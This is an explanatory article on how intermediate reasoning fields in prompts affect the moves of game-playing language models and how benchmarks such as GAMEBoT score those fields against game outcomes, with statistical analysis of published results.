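# Intermediate Reasoning Fields in Game-Playing Language Models: Effects on Move Quality and Methods of Scoring

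## What an intermediate field is and how its effect can be measured

Researchers often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play games. A program describes the position in words or symbols, the model writes a reply, and the program extracts a move from the reply and plays it. Designers can prompt the model for only the move, or they can require it to write certain named pieces of output first, such as where the ball will land, which squares would win, or what the opponent will probably do. Each of these pieces is called an intermediate field. Designers add fields because they hope the model will choose better moves, and because they can score the fields as well as the final result.

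### Games, and text that runs left to right

At each step of a game, the game is in some state, meaning all the facts about it, including cards nobody has turned over. The player receives an observation, which shows the whole state in tic-tac-toe but only part of it in poker. The player then picks a move, which changes the state, and the game eventually ends with a result. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a study of models that alternate between reasoning and acting, describes this process in a form that suits language models. At time t the player has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t), the record of observations o and moves a so far, and a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible move in that context.

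They then let the model write "thoughts" as well as moves. A thought doesn't move a piece or get a response from the game. It only adds to the context the model uses to choose its next move. An intermediate field is a thought with a label and a specified place in the model's output.

The place matters because most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, give the standard formula for a text x of L tokens:

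p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_L | x_1, …, x_{L−1})

Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so a field can influence a move only if it comes before that move. A field written after move 5 can still influence move 6 if the program keeps it in the context. The instruction to write a field might also shift a move, even when the field comes after the move, because the prompt comes before both.

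The order of the reasoning and the answer can make a very large difference. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, problems in which it had to find numbers in a long passage and combine them. It scored 91.8% when it wrote the reasoning first and 29.4% when it wrote the answer first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a prompt with named reasoning steps lost its benefit once the required format put the conclusion first. A template that lists "move" before "reason" is in effect an action-only prompt, because the model writes the reason after it has already given the move.

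Diffusion language models are the exception. They start from a fully masked text and fill in positions in whatever order the sampling method selects, so the order on the page is weak evidence of the order in which the model settled the text. One of them, LLaDA, fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% on the same problems when the answer had to come first. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) shows that a diffusion model can also finalize its answer while the reasoning printed above it is still unsettled.

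In a left-to-right model, a field written before the move can affect it, but may make no difference. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer each time. Averaged over their datasets, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. The answer almost never changed when the task was to pick one tool from a fixed set, which is probably the closest of their tasks to picking a move.

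### Three ways to ask for a move

Most comparisons in this area use two or three conditions. An action-only prompt requests only the move. A free-reasoning prompt, such as "think step by step", lets the model write whatever it likes before the move. A structured prompt specifies which fields the model must fill in before it moves, and in what order. Eliciting reasoning first goes back to chain-of-thought prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method by showing models a few solved problems with the steps written out.

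*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight games, uses a tic-tac-toe position as an example in its structured prompt. O is to move. Squares have the form (row, column), counted from zero.

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2
row 0      .       O       X
row 1      X       O       X
row 2      O       X       .
```

Correct replies under the three conditions could look like this:

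| Condition | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Action-only prompt | Move: (2,2) |
| Free reasoning | X already has two squares in the right-hand column and would complete it at (2,2). O has no winning square, so O has to block. Move: (2,2) |
| Structured prompt | Winning squares for O: None. Winning squares for X: (2,2). Move: (2,2) |

Blocking at (2,2) leads to a draw, and the only other legal move, (0,0), loses at once. The two fields nearly determine the move, and a model that wrongly writes "None" in the field for X omits the one fact that distinguishes the two squares. Choosing at random gives the right move half the time, so a single correct answer on this board is weak evidence.

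The action-only condition has become harder to interpret because many recent models produce hidden reasoning before the visible reply. These models may still reason this way when prompted for only a move.

### When a field helps

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the field is correct with probability q. When it is correct, the right move follows with probability u; when it is wrong, the right move follows anyway with probability v. The chance of the right move under the structured prompt is then

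qu + (1 − q)v

With an action-only prompt, the same model finds the right move with probability b. The field helps only if qu + (1 − q)v > b. When u > v, this means the accuracy q must exceed (b − v)/(u − v), and below that threshold the field does harm.

Suppose b = 0.60, u = 0.95 and v = 0.30. If the model fills in the field correctly 80% of the time (q = 0.80), it chooses the right move with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, a gain of 22 percentage points over b. If the field is correct only 40% of the time, the probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.56, which is lower than without the field. The break-even point is q ≈ 0.46.

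The total can also fall below 0.60 when the model nearly always writes the correct value but often fails to act on it, which is called the knowing–doing gap. With q = 0.9 and u = 0.6, the total is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57.

Sorting a log of moves by whether the field was correct can give badly misleading estimates of u and v. Suppose half of all positions are easy and half are hard. Whatever the prompt, the model gets both the field and the move right on easy positions and both wrong on hard ones. The estimates from the log are then u = 1 and v = 0, which suggests that the field determines whether the move is right. But q = 0.5, so the total is 0.5, the same as b. The field has no effect here, and the estimates differ only because the field and the move are wrong on the same positions.

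Experimenters can avoid this problem by editing the field and checking whether the move changes to match. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with twelve models on four benchmarks. None of the benchmarks is a game, but in each a fixed rule computes the correct decision from the field, as when the ticked items of a marking scheme add up to a grade. The study corrected fields that the model had got wrong, corrupted fields that it had got right, and asked for the decision again. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of cases in which the decision followed from both the original and the edited field was around 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it followed from the original. Corrupting a correct field changed the decision more reliably than correcting a wrong one repaired it. If games behave the same way, supplying a model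 with correct fields will gain less than the difference between u and v in the log suggests.

A field may still be useful even if the model follows it only loosely. In the same study, writing a query before judging a statement about a table raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49 on average, although the judgment was consistent with the query both before and after editing in only about 22% of cases. In chemistry grading, the field raised accuracy only from 0.27 to 0.28. An experimenter could run the same editing test on the board above by overwriting the field for X with "None" and counting how often the model stops blocking.

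### Two kinds of score

An outcome score measures the result of play in wins, draws, losses, reward or task success. An intermediate score measures how often the fields match the ground truth, meaning the correct values that a program computes from the rules and the state.

In the model above, the intermediate score estimates q. It gives no information about u, v or b, so a field with a high score may help play, hurt it or have no effect. The outcome score does reflect the effect on play, but only after many moves, and it does not change linearly with move quality. Suppose a player must find three right moves in a row to avoid defeat, and that errors are independent. A player who finds the right move at a rate of 0.60 then avoids defeat in 22% of games, and one with a rate of 0.82 does so in 55%. In a game where errors matter less, the same improvement in moves might barely change the results.

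### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can credit a difference in results to the fields only if everything else is the same in both conditions. In practice, five other things tend to differ.

- The number of tokens. Fields make replies longer, and length alone may buy the model extra computation. Wei and colleagues checked this on grade-school mathematics problems with LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time. It solved 6.5% when it answered directly, 14.3% with a chain of thought, 6.4% with a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% with the reasoning placed after the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) likewise reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. That no longer holds across the board: *Reading Between the Dots*, from 2026, finds that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 carry out multi-step computation over meaningless filler tokens. A test of recent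 models therefore needs a condition with filler of the same length. It also needs a limit on reply length generous enough that the longer replies reach their move.

- Strategic advice. The tic-tac-toe prompt of Lin and colleagues contains the fields, but also guidance on which square to open with and an instruction to block the opponent's winning move. Set against a bare action-only prompt, it tests the advice and the fields together. Putting the same advice in both prompts would separate them.

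- Worked examples. That prompt also contains the board above with the checks carried out line by line. Examples can matter a great deal, and so can their author: on a task of tracking whether a coin is heads or tails after several flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. Yao and colleagues show a clean way to build the control. They took the example trajectories from their reasoning prompt and deleted the thoughts, so that both prompts demonstrated the same actions.

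- Illegal and unreadable moves. A longer format offers more chances to break it, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often never arrived at an answer a program could parse. The penalty then matters. If 5% of replies are unreadable and each one forfeits the game, a player who makes four moves per game loses about 19% of games on format alone. An experimenter can instead ask again or substitute a random legal move. Lin and colleagues, for their part, entered a flat −0.5 in the averages for models that rarely produced a valid move in Checkers. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, prevents many such failures but changes how the model generates its reply. Any of these rules is defensible if it applies to both conditions and the experimenter reports the failures separately.

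- The number of games. Lin and colleagues play 20 games per pairing, with each side moving first in ten, which deals with the first-move advantage but not with luck. Between two equal players in a game without draws, a given side wins 12 or more out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The same 60% share over 200 games would come up by luck about three times in a thousand. A cheaper design gives both prompts the same fixed set of positions and looks only at those where one prompt finds the right move and the other misses it. McNemar's test, which *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies to model answers before and after an intervention, suits such paired data. It needs far fewer moves than full games do, though it measures the quality of moves on the chosen positions and leaves open how many games they would win.

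## Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four: do structured prompts win more games?

Lin and colleagues had each of five models play tic-tac-toe and Connect Four against itself, with one side using a structured prompt and the other a plainer one. The side with the structured prompt won most of the decisive games in tic-tac-toe and a smaller majority in Connect Four, though its prompt also included playing advice, which may explain part of the advantage.

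### How GAMEBoT divides a move into questions

Lin and colleagues used GAMEBoT to compare 17 models. For each of its eight games, they chose two or three questions that matter for the move and have answers a program can check. The model writes its answers under fixed labels in square brackets, then moves.

| Game | What the model must write before its move |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Squares that would win for it; squares that would win for the opponent |
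| Connect Four | The same two lists, for four in a row |
| Othello | Whether it can take a corner; squares that would wedge a piece between two of the opponent's edge pieces |
| Checkers | Moves that gain a king; moves that lose a piece for nothing |
| Pong | The ball's direction; the height at which it will reach the paddle |
| Surround (a form of Snake) | What lies in the four neighbouring cells; which moves are possible; which of them leave at least ten free cells |
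| Texas hold'em | The winning probability of its two private cards; the rank of its best five-card hand |
| Negotiation | What the opponent's latest offer is worth to it; what its own offer is worth to it |

The questions had to be moderately difficult, because models can't answer very hard ones, and very easy ones leave the model with nearly all the work of choosing a move.

In tic-tac-toe the prompt sets out this procedure:

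1. Locate your own pieces and the opponent's.
2. For every legal move, check the row, the column and any diagonal through that square, and decide whether either side would complete a line there.
3. Write the list of squares that win for you, then the list of squares that win for the opponent, with "None" for an empty list.
4. If you have a winning square, take it. Otherwise block the opponent's. If neither list has an entry, follow the advice on openings.
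5. State your conclusion and your move.

The third and fourth steps amount to a very simple program. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) compares language models with almost the same program, a "one-step" player that takes an immediate win, otherwise blocks the opponent's, and otherwise makes a default move. A model that fills in both fields correctly and obeys the rule matches this player whenever either side has a winning square.

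Such a player is open to forks, which are moves that create two threats at once. In this position it is O's turn:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2
row 0      O       .       .
row 1      .       X       .
row 2      .       .       X
```

Neither side can win on the next move, so the correct entry in both fields is "None", which doesn't help O choose a move. O can draw only by taking one of the two empty corners, and every edge square loses. If O plays (1,2), for example, X replies at (2,1) and threatens both (0,1) and (2,0). The prompt's advice for this position is that O's next piece should not border its previous one. That excludes two of the losing squares, (0,1) and (1,0), but permits the other two.

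### What happened when each model played itself

Lin and colleagues used a generic prompt as well as the action-only prompt. The generic prompt gave the rules, the position and the output format, and added "Let's think step by step". Each pairing lasted 20 games. The results below show wins, draws and losses in tic-tac-toe for the side with the structured prompt, and its wins and losses in Connect Four, where no game was drawn.

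| Model | Tic-tac-toe, against action-only | Tic-tac-toe, against "step by step" | Connect Four, against action-only | Connect Four, against "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18–0–2 | 14–1–5 | 15–5 | 12–8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13–3–4 | 12–5–3 | 11–9 | 12–8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9–7–4 | 7–9–4 | 12–8 | 10–10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13–4–3 | 7–7–6 | 11–9 | 11–9 |
| LLaMA3.1-70b | 16–0–4 | 14–0–6 | 14–6 | 13–7 |
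| **Total** | **69–14–17** | **54–22–24** | **63–37** | **58–42** |

With a draw counted as half a point, the structured prompt scored 76 out of 100 in tic-tac-toe against the action-only prompt and 65 against "step by step". Some of its advantage over the action-only prompt therefore probably comes from reasoning of any kind before the move. Lin and colleagues could have tested this by playing the two plainer prompts against each other, but they did not.

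Chance could produce some of these margins. If two prompts are equally good, each decisive game is like a coin toss. The probability that n decisive games split at least as unevenly as w wins to n − w losses, in either direction, is then

p = 2 · [C(n, w) + C(n, w+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k games out of n.

| Comparison | Decisive games | Split | Probability if the prompts were equal |
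|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, against action-only | 86 | 69–17 | less than one in a million |
| Connect Four, against action-only | 100 | 63–37 | about 1.2% |
| Tic-tac-toe, against "step by step" | 78 | 54–24 | about 0.1% |
| Connect Four, against "step by step" | 100 | 58–42 | about 13% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the tic-tac-toe results and is unlikely to explain the 63 to 37 score, but it could easily explain the 58 to 42 score. A score of 58 to 42 is compatible with a true win rate from about 48% to 67%, and reliably detecting a true rate of 58% would take around 300 games.

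The evidence for any single model is weaker. Of the ten pairings against "step by step", only GPT-4o mini's 12–3 in tic-tac-toe would have a probability below 5% if the two prompts were equally good, and one such result in ten is not surprising. With the structured prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 10 games and lost 10 in Connect Four, and won 7, lost 4 and drew 9 in tic-tac-toe. It may have gained nothing from the prompt, but a fair-sized gain might not show up in 20 games. General ability doesn't explain the difference between models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the two highest average scores in the benchmark and GPT-4o gained a lot.

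These probabilities also assume that the games are independent, which isn't true if a model repeats itself. When Sha and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, play 200 games of tic-tac-toe against a simple program, only 96 of the games were distinct. After an automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt, the number of distinct games fell to 6. Lin and colleagues left the models' sampling settings at their defaults to get varied games. If many games were still repeats, the real probabilities are higher than those in the table.

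The gain was probably smaller in Connect Four because all five models filled in its fields correctly much less often than the tic-tac-toe fields, and a field that is usually wrong gives little help.

### Fields, advice or example?

Neither plainer prompt contained the strategic advice or the worked example. In Connect Four, the advice includes playing near the centre and never filling the square directly below one where the opponent would win. Both tips could improve play even without a reasoning field. Lin and colleagues ran no ablation, which would have removed one component at a time, so their totals measure only the components' combined effect.

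In tic-tac-toe, Claude 3 Sonnet won 13 to 3 against the same model prompted for actions only, although it scored only 0.18 out of 1 on each of the two fields in the main benchmark. This suggests that the fields don't fully explain the advantage. If the model filled them in that badly, the advice, the example or just the length of the reply may have mattered more.

Lin and colleagues show one game in which the checking procedure seems to have made the difference. LLaMA3.1-70b was playing O. It held two squares of a diagonal and X held two squares of the bottom row, and (2,2) would complete either line. With the generic prompt, the model played (0,2), wrongly reasoning that this gave X no immediate chance to win. It had overlooked that either side could win at (2,2). With the structured prompt, it checked (2,2) line by line, found that the square won for both sides, played it and won. This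 is a single game chosen as an illustration, but it shows how the checks can work, by leading the model to examine a square it had missed.

The simplest ablation would delete the two bracketed lists and the checking instructions from the structured prompt and keep the rest. The worked example also demonstrates the checks, so it would need to be cut down to the board and the correct move. If the win rate stayed the same, the lists were not responsible for it. The reverse test would add the lists to the action-only prompt, without the advice or the example. Testing every combination of lists, advice and example would take eight prompts, which is practical if all eight are tested on the same fixed positions.

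Sha and colleagues collected a suitable set of 200 positions each for ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants, balanced across five kinds: the player can win, must block, can create a fork, must prevent one, or has only a positional choice. If the fields do what Lin and colleagues intended, they should help in the win and block positions and hardly at all in the fork positions. Opening advice should show the opposite pattern.

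Existing ablations cover parts of this design. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), a study of repeated decisions, compares its original prompt with one that lacks the worked examples and one that adds hints. The hints combine strategic tips with an instruction to explain the decision step by step, so that version mixes advice and reasoning, as GAMEBoT's prompt does.

Banfi and Gamage (2026), in *LLMs for Game Theory*, varied examples and reasoning separately in tic-tac-toe, using LLaMA-7B, a weak model from 2023. The examples were similar boards with their best moves. The score is wins minus losses, as a percentage of games:

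| | No examples | Fixed number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | −11.6 | −5.2 |
| One chain of reasoning | −8.2 | −2.6 |

Examples alone added 6.4 points and reasoning alone added 3.4, but with 100 games per cell, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The reported average of −11.6% is also odd, because 100 games scored in whole points can't produce it, so the experiment's design is more useful than its results.

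The evidence for advice alone is somewhat better and comes from a much newer model. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its earlier tic-tac-toe games, with comments on each move. In one condition the model also condensed those comments into about twenty general rules, which it then read before every move. Against a perfect opponent, the rules raised the share of drawn games from 82.6% to 86.8%, averaged over ten runs. The one-sided p-value is 0.039, and a two-sided p-value would be near 0.08. Written rules could therefore plausibly improve results by a few percentage points, even for a model that already reasons before it answers.

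Sha and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to rewrite Qwen3-8B's prompt with advice learned from the model's failures. The best prompt made the model considerably stronger, but the model still fell well short of the one-step player. It would reach that player's level if it correctly listed immediate wins and blocks and acted on the lists.

Reasoning without prescribed fields has had mixed results in these games. Sha and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same prompt with its thinking mode on and off, and sampled eight moves per position. Thinking clearly improved the moves in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but had little effect or made them worse in three variants with larger boards or different winning shapes. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) cites a similar finding from GTBench, a set of ten game-theoretic tasks where chain-of-thought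 prompting did not consistently help.

A structured reply format helps little if the model can't play the game. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, required three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. Before reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe, the models chose a best move in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 27% to 76% afterward. Choosing legal moves at random would have beaten the earlier scores, since a random legal move is among the best 39% of the time even in positions with five or more legal moves. The models were probably naming illegal moves before the training, which would make those scores poor evidence on whether reasoning improves a competent player's choice.

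### How well the models play

The players in GAMEBoT's prompt comparison were weak. A prompt can help a model win many games against a copy of itself and still leave it far from playing well. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, as Topsakal and colleagues note, so every decisive game contains at least one losing mistake. GPT-4o played 20 games against its action-only self without a draw. Against minimax, a program that searches every continuation to the end of the game, it lost 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and drew two. It also lost all 20 of its Connect Four games to a minimax program.

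By August 2026, models played tic-tac-toe much better. Rada and Lisý tested nine models, most of them with reasoning effort set to high. The models used hidden reasoning and returned a move in a fixed format, with no prescribed reasoning fields. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a perfect opponent. In this version of Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of four piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. With starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second player can always win, so a model can win at most the 50 games in which it moves second.

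| Model | Tic-tac-toe: optimal moves | Tic-tac-toe: draws out of 100 | Nim: wins out of a possible 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 50 |
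| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 50 |

The percentages exclude positions where every legal move is equally good. Most games that were not drawn were losses, but GPT-OSS 120B failed to return a legal move in eight games and GPT-5 nano in two.

No prompt can improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's tic-tac-toe against this opponent, and most of the models have no room to improve in Nim. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller models still err on 4% to 12% of the tic-tac-toe moves that matter, and they need a lot of reasoning to do that well. GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 73.1% of the time at low effort, using about 1,100 tokens per move, and 88.0% of the time at high effort, using about 7,200. A short structured prompt that matched the high-effort result at low effort would be useful for the token savings alone, but Rada and Lisý did not test one.

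Some of the remaining errors seem to come from misreading the board. Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15. GLM-5.2 went from 95.7% optimal moves to 100% in the disguised version, and Qwen 3.5 from 94.9% to 100%. Among Nagar and Tan's much smaller models, the strongest after training found an optimal move 73% of the time when the prompt described the position in words and 44% when it showed the board as a drawing. A field that restates the position in a more convenient form might therefore help more than one that offers strategy.

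Connect Four leaves far more room for improvement than tic-tac-toe. The first player can force a win, but the game is long and has an enormous number of positions. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play ten games each against Monte Carlo tree search, a strong but imperfect program that rates moves by playing out thousands of partly random continuations. None of the models won a game. They lost after an average of 10.9, 13.9 and 6.2 of their own moves, respectively, whereas perfect play by both sides lasts at least 20 moves each. Winning none of ten games is still compatible with a true win rate of up to 28%, and stronger models have come out since.

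Nobody in these studies gave the three models GAMEBoT's Connect Four fields. The fields might not suit them, because Lin and colleagues found that too much structure could hold reasoning models back and wrote a looser prompt for them. The fields' usefulness also depends on how the models lost, which average game length doesn't show. If the models overlooked single threats, a correct list of the opponent's winning squares would have saved them, at least for a while, but it would have come one move too late against double threats. Checking the position before each losing move would show which kind of loss was more common.

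## Pong, poker and Connect Four: scoring the reasoning as well as the result

The comparison of prompts in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four counted only wins. In GAMEBoT's main tournament, Lin and colleagues also scored the fields that each model wrote before its move. The two scores rank the 17 models in nearly the same order overall, but they often disagree in individual games. The reasons include poor paddle aim and a model leaving out its answers.

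### How GAMEBoT marks a field

A program compares each field with the ground truth, and Lin and colleagues use two kinds of mark. When the possible answers come up about equally often, the mark is accuracy, the share of entries that are correct. The direction of the ball in Pong is one such field. Accuracy works badly when one answer dominates. Most positions in Connect Four contain no immediate win, so a model could write "None" on every turn, without looking at the board, and be right most of the time. For fields like this Lin and colleagues use the F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "None" and counts only squares:

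F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of winning squares the model listed, FP (false positives) is the number of squares it listed that don't win, and FN (false negatives) is the number of winning squares it missed. Suppose a model sees 100 positions, of which 10 have exactly one winning square and 90 have none:

| What the model does | TP | FP | FN | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
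| Writes "None" every time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Finds 6 of the 10, and names a wrong square in 4 of the empty positions | 6 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.60 |

The intermediate score for a game, I, runs from 0 to 1 and is supposed to be the plain average of the field scores. The published scores for Surround don't follow that formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.22 on the three fields, which average 0.73, but its published score is 0.61. Its score and those of the other models fit a weighted average in which the third and hardest field counts for half.

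The outcome score, O, ranges from −1 to 1. It is the average result over all games, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In poker and negotiation, O is instead the reward earned as a share of the maximum. Each model played 340 matches of each game. A player that chose its moves at random averaged −0.40.

### What the average of the two means

GAMEBoT's public leaderboard ranks the models by a third number, (O + I)/2. The two halves have different ranges, which quietly sets a rate of exchange between them. If a model wins a share w of its games and never draws, then O = 2w − 1, and the average is

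w + I/2 − 1/2

One extra percentage point of wins therefore counts as much as two extra points on the fields. Lin and colleagues give no reason for this rate. It would be one to one if they had scored a loss as 0 and a draw as a half.

The average also counts some successes twice, because a field that improves a move raises I immediately and may raise O later. An average of 0 is ambiguous too, because a model with O = −0.3 and I = 0.3 scores the same as one that wins half its games and gets every field wrong.

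Averaging the outcome and reasoning scores hardly affects the overall ranking, since it only reorders models whose outcome scores are close. It matters more in a single game, where it can rank a model above one with better results. In Pong, Claude 3 Haiku had a lower outcome score than Jamba-1.5-large (−0.32 against −0.20), but it filled in the reasoning fields much better (0.80 against 0.53), so it ranks higher in the Pong column (0.240 against 0.165).

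### A wrong field and a right move

A worked example in the Pong prompt shows how loosely a field and a move can be connected. The model controls the right-hand paddle, at x = 140. The walls are at y = 16 and y = 176, and y increases upward. In three successive frames the ball is at (71, 136), (75, 144) and (79, 152). The paddle now covers y = 59 to y = 75.

1. The ball is moving right and up, so the first field is "Right Up".
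2. It rises 8 units for every 4 it travels to the right, a slope of 2. Its path is y = 2x − 6.
3. At x = 140 this gives y = 274, which is far above the upper wall, so the ball must bounce first.
4. It reaches the wall, y = 176, at x = 91.
5. From there it falls with a slope of −2. It has 49 units left to travel, so it arrives at 176 − 2 × 49 = 78. The second field is 78.
6. The top of the paddle is at 75, so the paddle must move up.

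A model that leaves out the bounce writes 274. The program marks the field as wrong, but 274 is also above 75, so the model still correctly moves up.

This can happen often, because the game reduces every prediction to one of three actions. Of the 161 whole-number heights between the walls, 101 lie above this paddle and lead to the same move, so a model that guessed a height at random would move correctly 63% of the time. When the ball is travelling left, the prompt tells the model to return to the middle of the screen, so the predicted height doesn't affect the move.

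The same mistake can also lead to a wrong move. Two frames earlier, the paddle covered 66 to 82. If it were still there, the right action would be to stay still, but the model that wrote 274 would move the paddle away from the ball. The intermediate score is the same in both cases. To make the score track play more closely, the program could also work out which action the written height implies and mark that action.

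### Where the two scores agree and where they part

GPT-4o had the best averages on both measures, 0.52 for the fields (I) and 0.42 for outcomes (O). Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two averages is 0.92, where 1 would mean they rise together in a straight line. Lin and colleagues conclude that the field scores are highly predictive of results.

That correlation is weaker evidence for the fields than it looks. The tournament includes models that play little better than chance, and a stronger model will tend to do better at both filling in the fields and winning games, whether or not one helps the other. In Pong alone the correlation is 0.75, but it is −0.28 among the eight models that scored above 0.85 on Pong's fields, so the field score stops predicting who wins once models are reasonably good at the fields. In poker the correlation over all 17 models is 0.32, which could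 easily be chance.

| Game | Model | Fields (I, 0 to 1) | Outcome (O, −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Pong | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Pong | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Texas hold'em | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Texas hold'em | LLaMA3.1-405b | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Texas hold'em | LLaMA3.1-70b | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Texas hold'em | Mistral Nemo | 0.13 | 0.35 |
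| Texas hold'em | Gemini-Pro | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Connect Four | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in Pong is 0.33, which is too large to be luck, since chance would shift an outcome score by about 0.1 in either direction over 340 independent games. Lin and colleagues found the cause by watching recordings and reading the logs. The model predicted the ball's arrival accurately but then kept trying to line up the exact centre of its paddle with it, although the prompt suggested hitting the ball near the paddle's edge. Because the game skips frames, the paddle often couldn't stop at the exact spot, so it swung back and forth around the target and sometimes missed. The high field score ruled out bad predictions and left the step from prediction to action as the likely source of the problem. But neither field covers that step, so the scores alone could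 not have identified the fault.

In poker, some errors lose more chips than others. LLaMA3.1-70b sometimes misread its hand, for instance by taking two pair for a full house, then bet heavily and lost all its chips. This misreading counts as one wrong entry in the intermediate score, the same as mistaking a pair for nothing and folding for a small loss.

The poker fields also leave out most of what makes poker hard. To fill in the winning probability, the model only has to look up its two private cards in a table in the prompt. Neither that field nor the hand-rank field covers what the opponent probably holds or whether a call is worth its price. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both fields but still folded too readily, sometimes when they could have stayed in for free and despite instructions in the prompt to do so. Gemini-Pro and Mistral Nemo won a lot while filling in almost no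 fields correctly. Lin and colleagues don't explain those two results, so it is unclear whether the models had a sound way of playing that the fields missed or met opponents who folded too much.

### Fields that every model fails

All 17 models scored close to zero on some fields. The best score for finding "wedges" in Othello was 0.05, and the best for spotting moves that lose a piece for nothing in Checkers was 0.03. In Connect Four, the best score for listing the opponent's winning squares was 0.16. In Surround, models that read the four neighbouring cells almost perfectly could not tell which moves left them ten free cells. The highest score on that task was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.22.

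Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of steps needed to find a wedge. A model has to pick out the edge pieces, see which belong to the opponent, decide which of those are stable (impossible to flip), find a gap between two of them and check that a move there is legal.

The wedges may have a different explanation. The prompt illustrates a wedge with two black pieces on an edge, an empty square between them and empty squares on either side. Those pieces aren't strictly stable, because White could later take the squares on both sides of one and flip it. A marking program that applied the strict definition would reject the prompt's example. When every model fails a field, a designer should have a strong human player fill it in for a few dozen positions. If the human fails too, the field or its ground truth is at fault.

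A field that no model can fill in lowers every model's average without distinguishing between them. Half of the Othello score comes from the wedges, so even a model that spotted corners perfectly would have scored little more than 0.5.

### DeepSeek R1: poor reasoning or missing answers?

Lin and colleagues later added five newer models in Connect Four, most of which reason at length before replying. The best model in the original tournament had an intermediate score of 0.19 in this game.

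| Model | F1 on the fields | Results |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.873 | beat DeepSeek R1 10–6 |
| o1-preview | 0.854 | tied with DeepSeek R1 8–8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.396 | beat Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6–4, lost to DeepSeek R1 3–7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.253 | beat GPT-4o 6–4, lost to Gemini 2.0 Pro 4–6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.176 | beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7–3, tied with o1-preview 8–8, lost to o3-mini-high 6–10 |

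R1 tied with o1-preview although its field score was about a fifth as high. These matches are short, so an 8–8 result is compatible with R1 winning anywhere from 25% to 75% of games in the long run. Still, a player that really overlooked most immediate wins and threats would struggle to tie with one that saw nearly all of them.

There is a simpler explanation in the logs. R1 repeatedly wrote "wait" and reconsidered, and it often didn't write the required lists or wrote them in a form that was hard to interpret. When a list is missing, every square that belonged on it counts as missed. If a model's lists were perfect but it left out so many that they covered only one winning square in ten, its F1 would be 2 × 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18, almost exactly R1's score. A model that always wrote the lists but nearly always got them wrong could get the same score.

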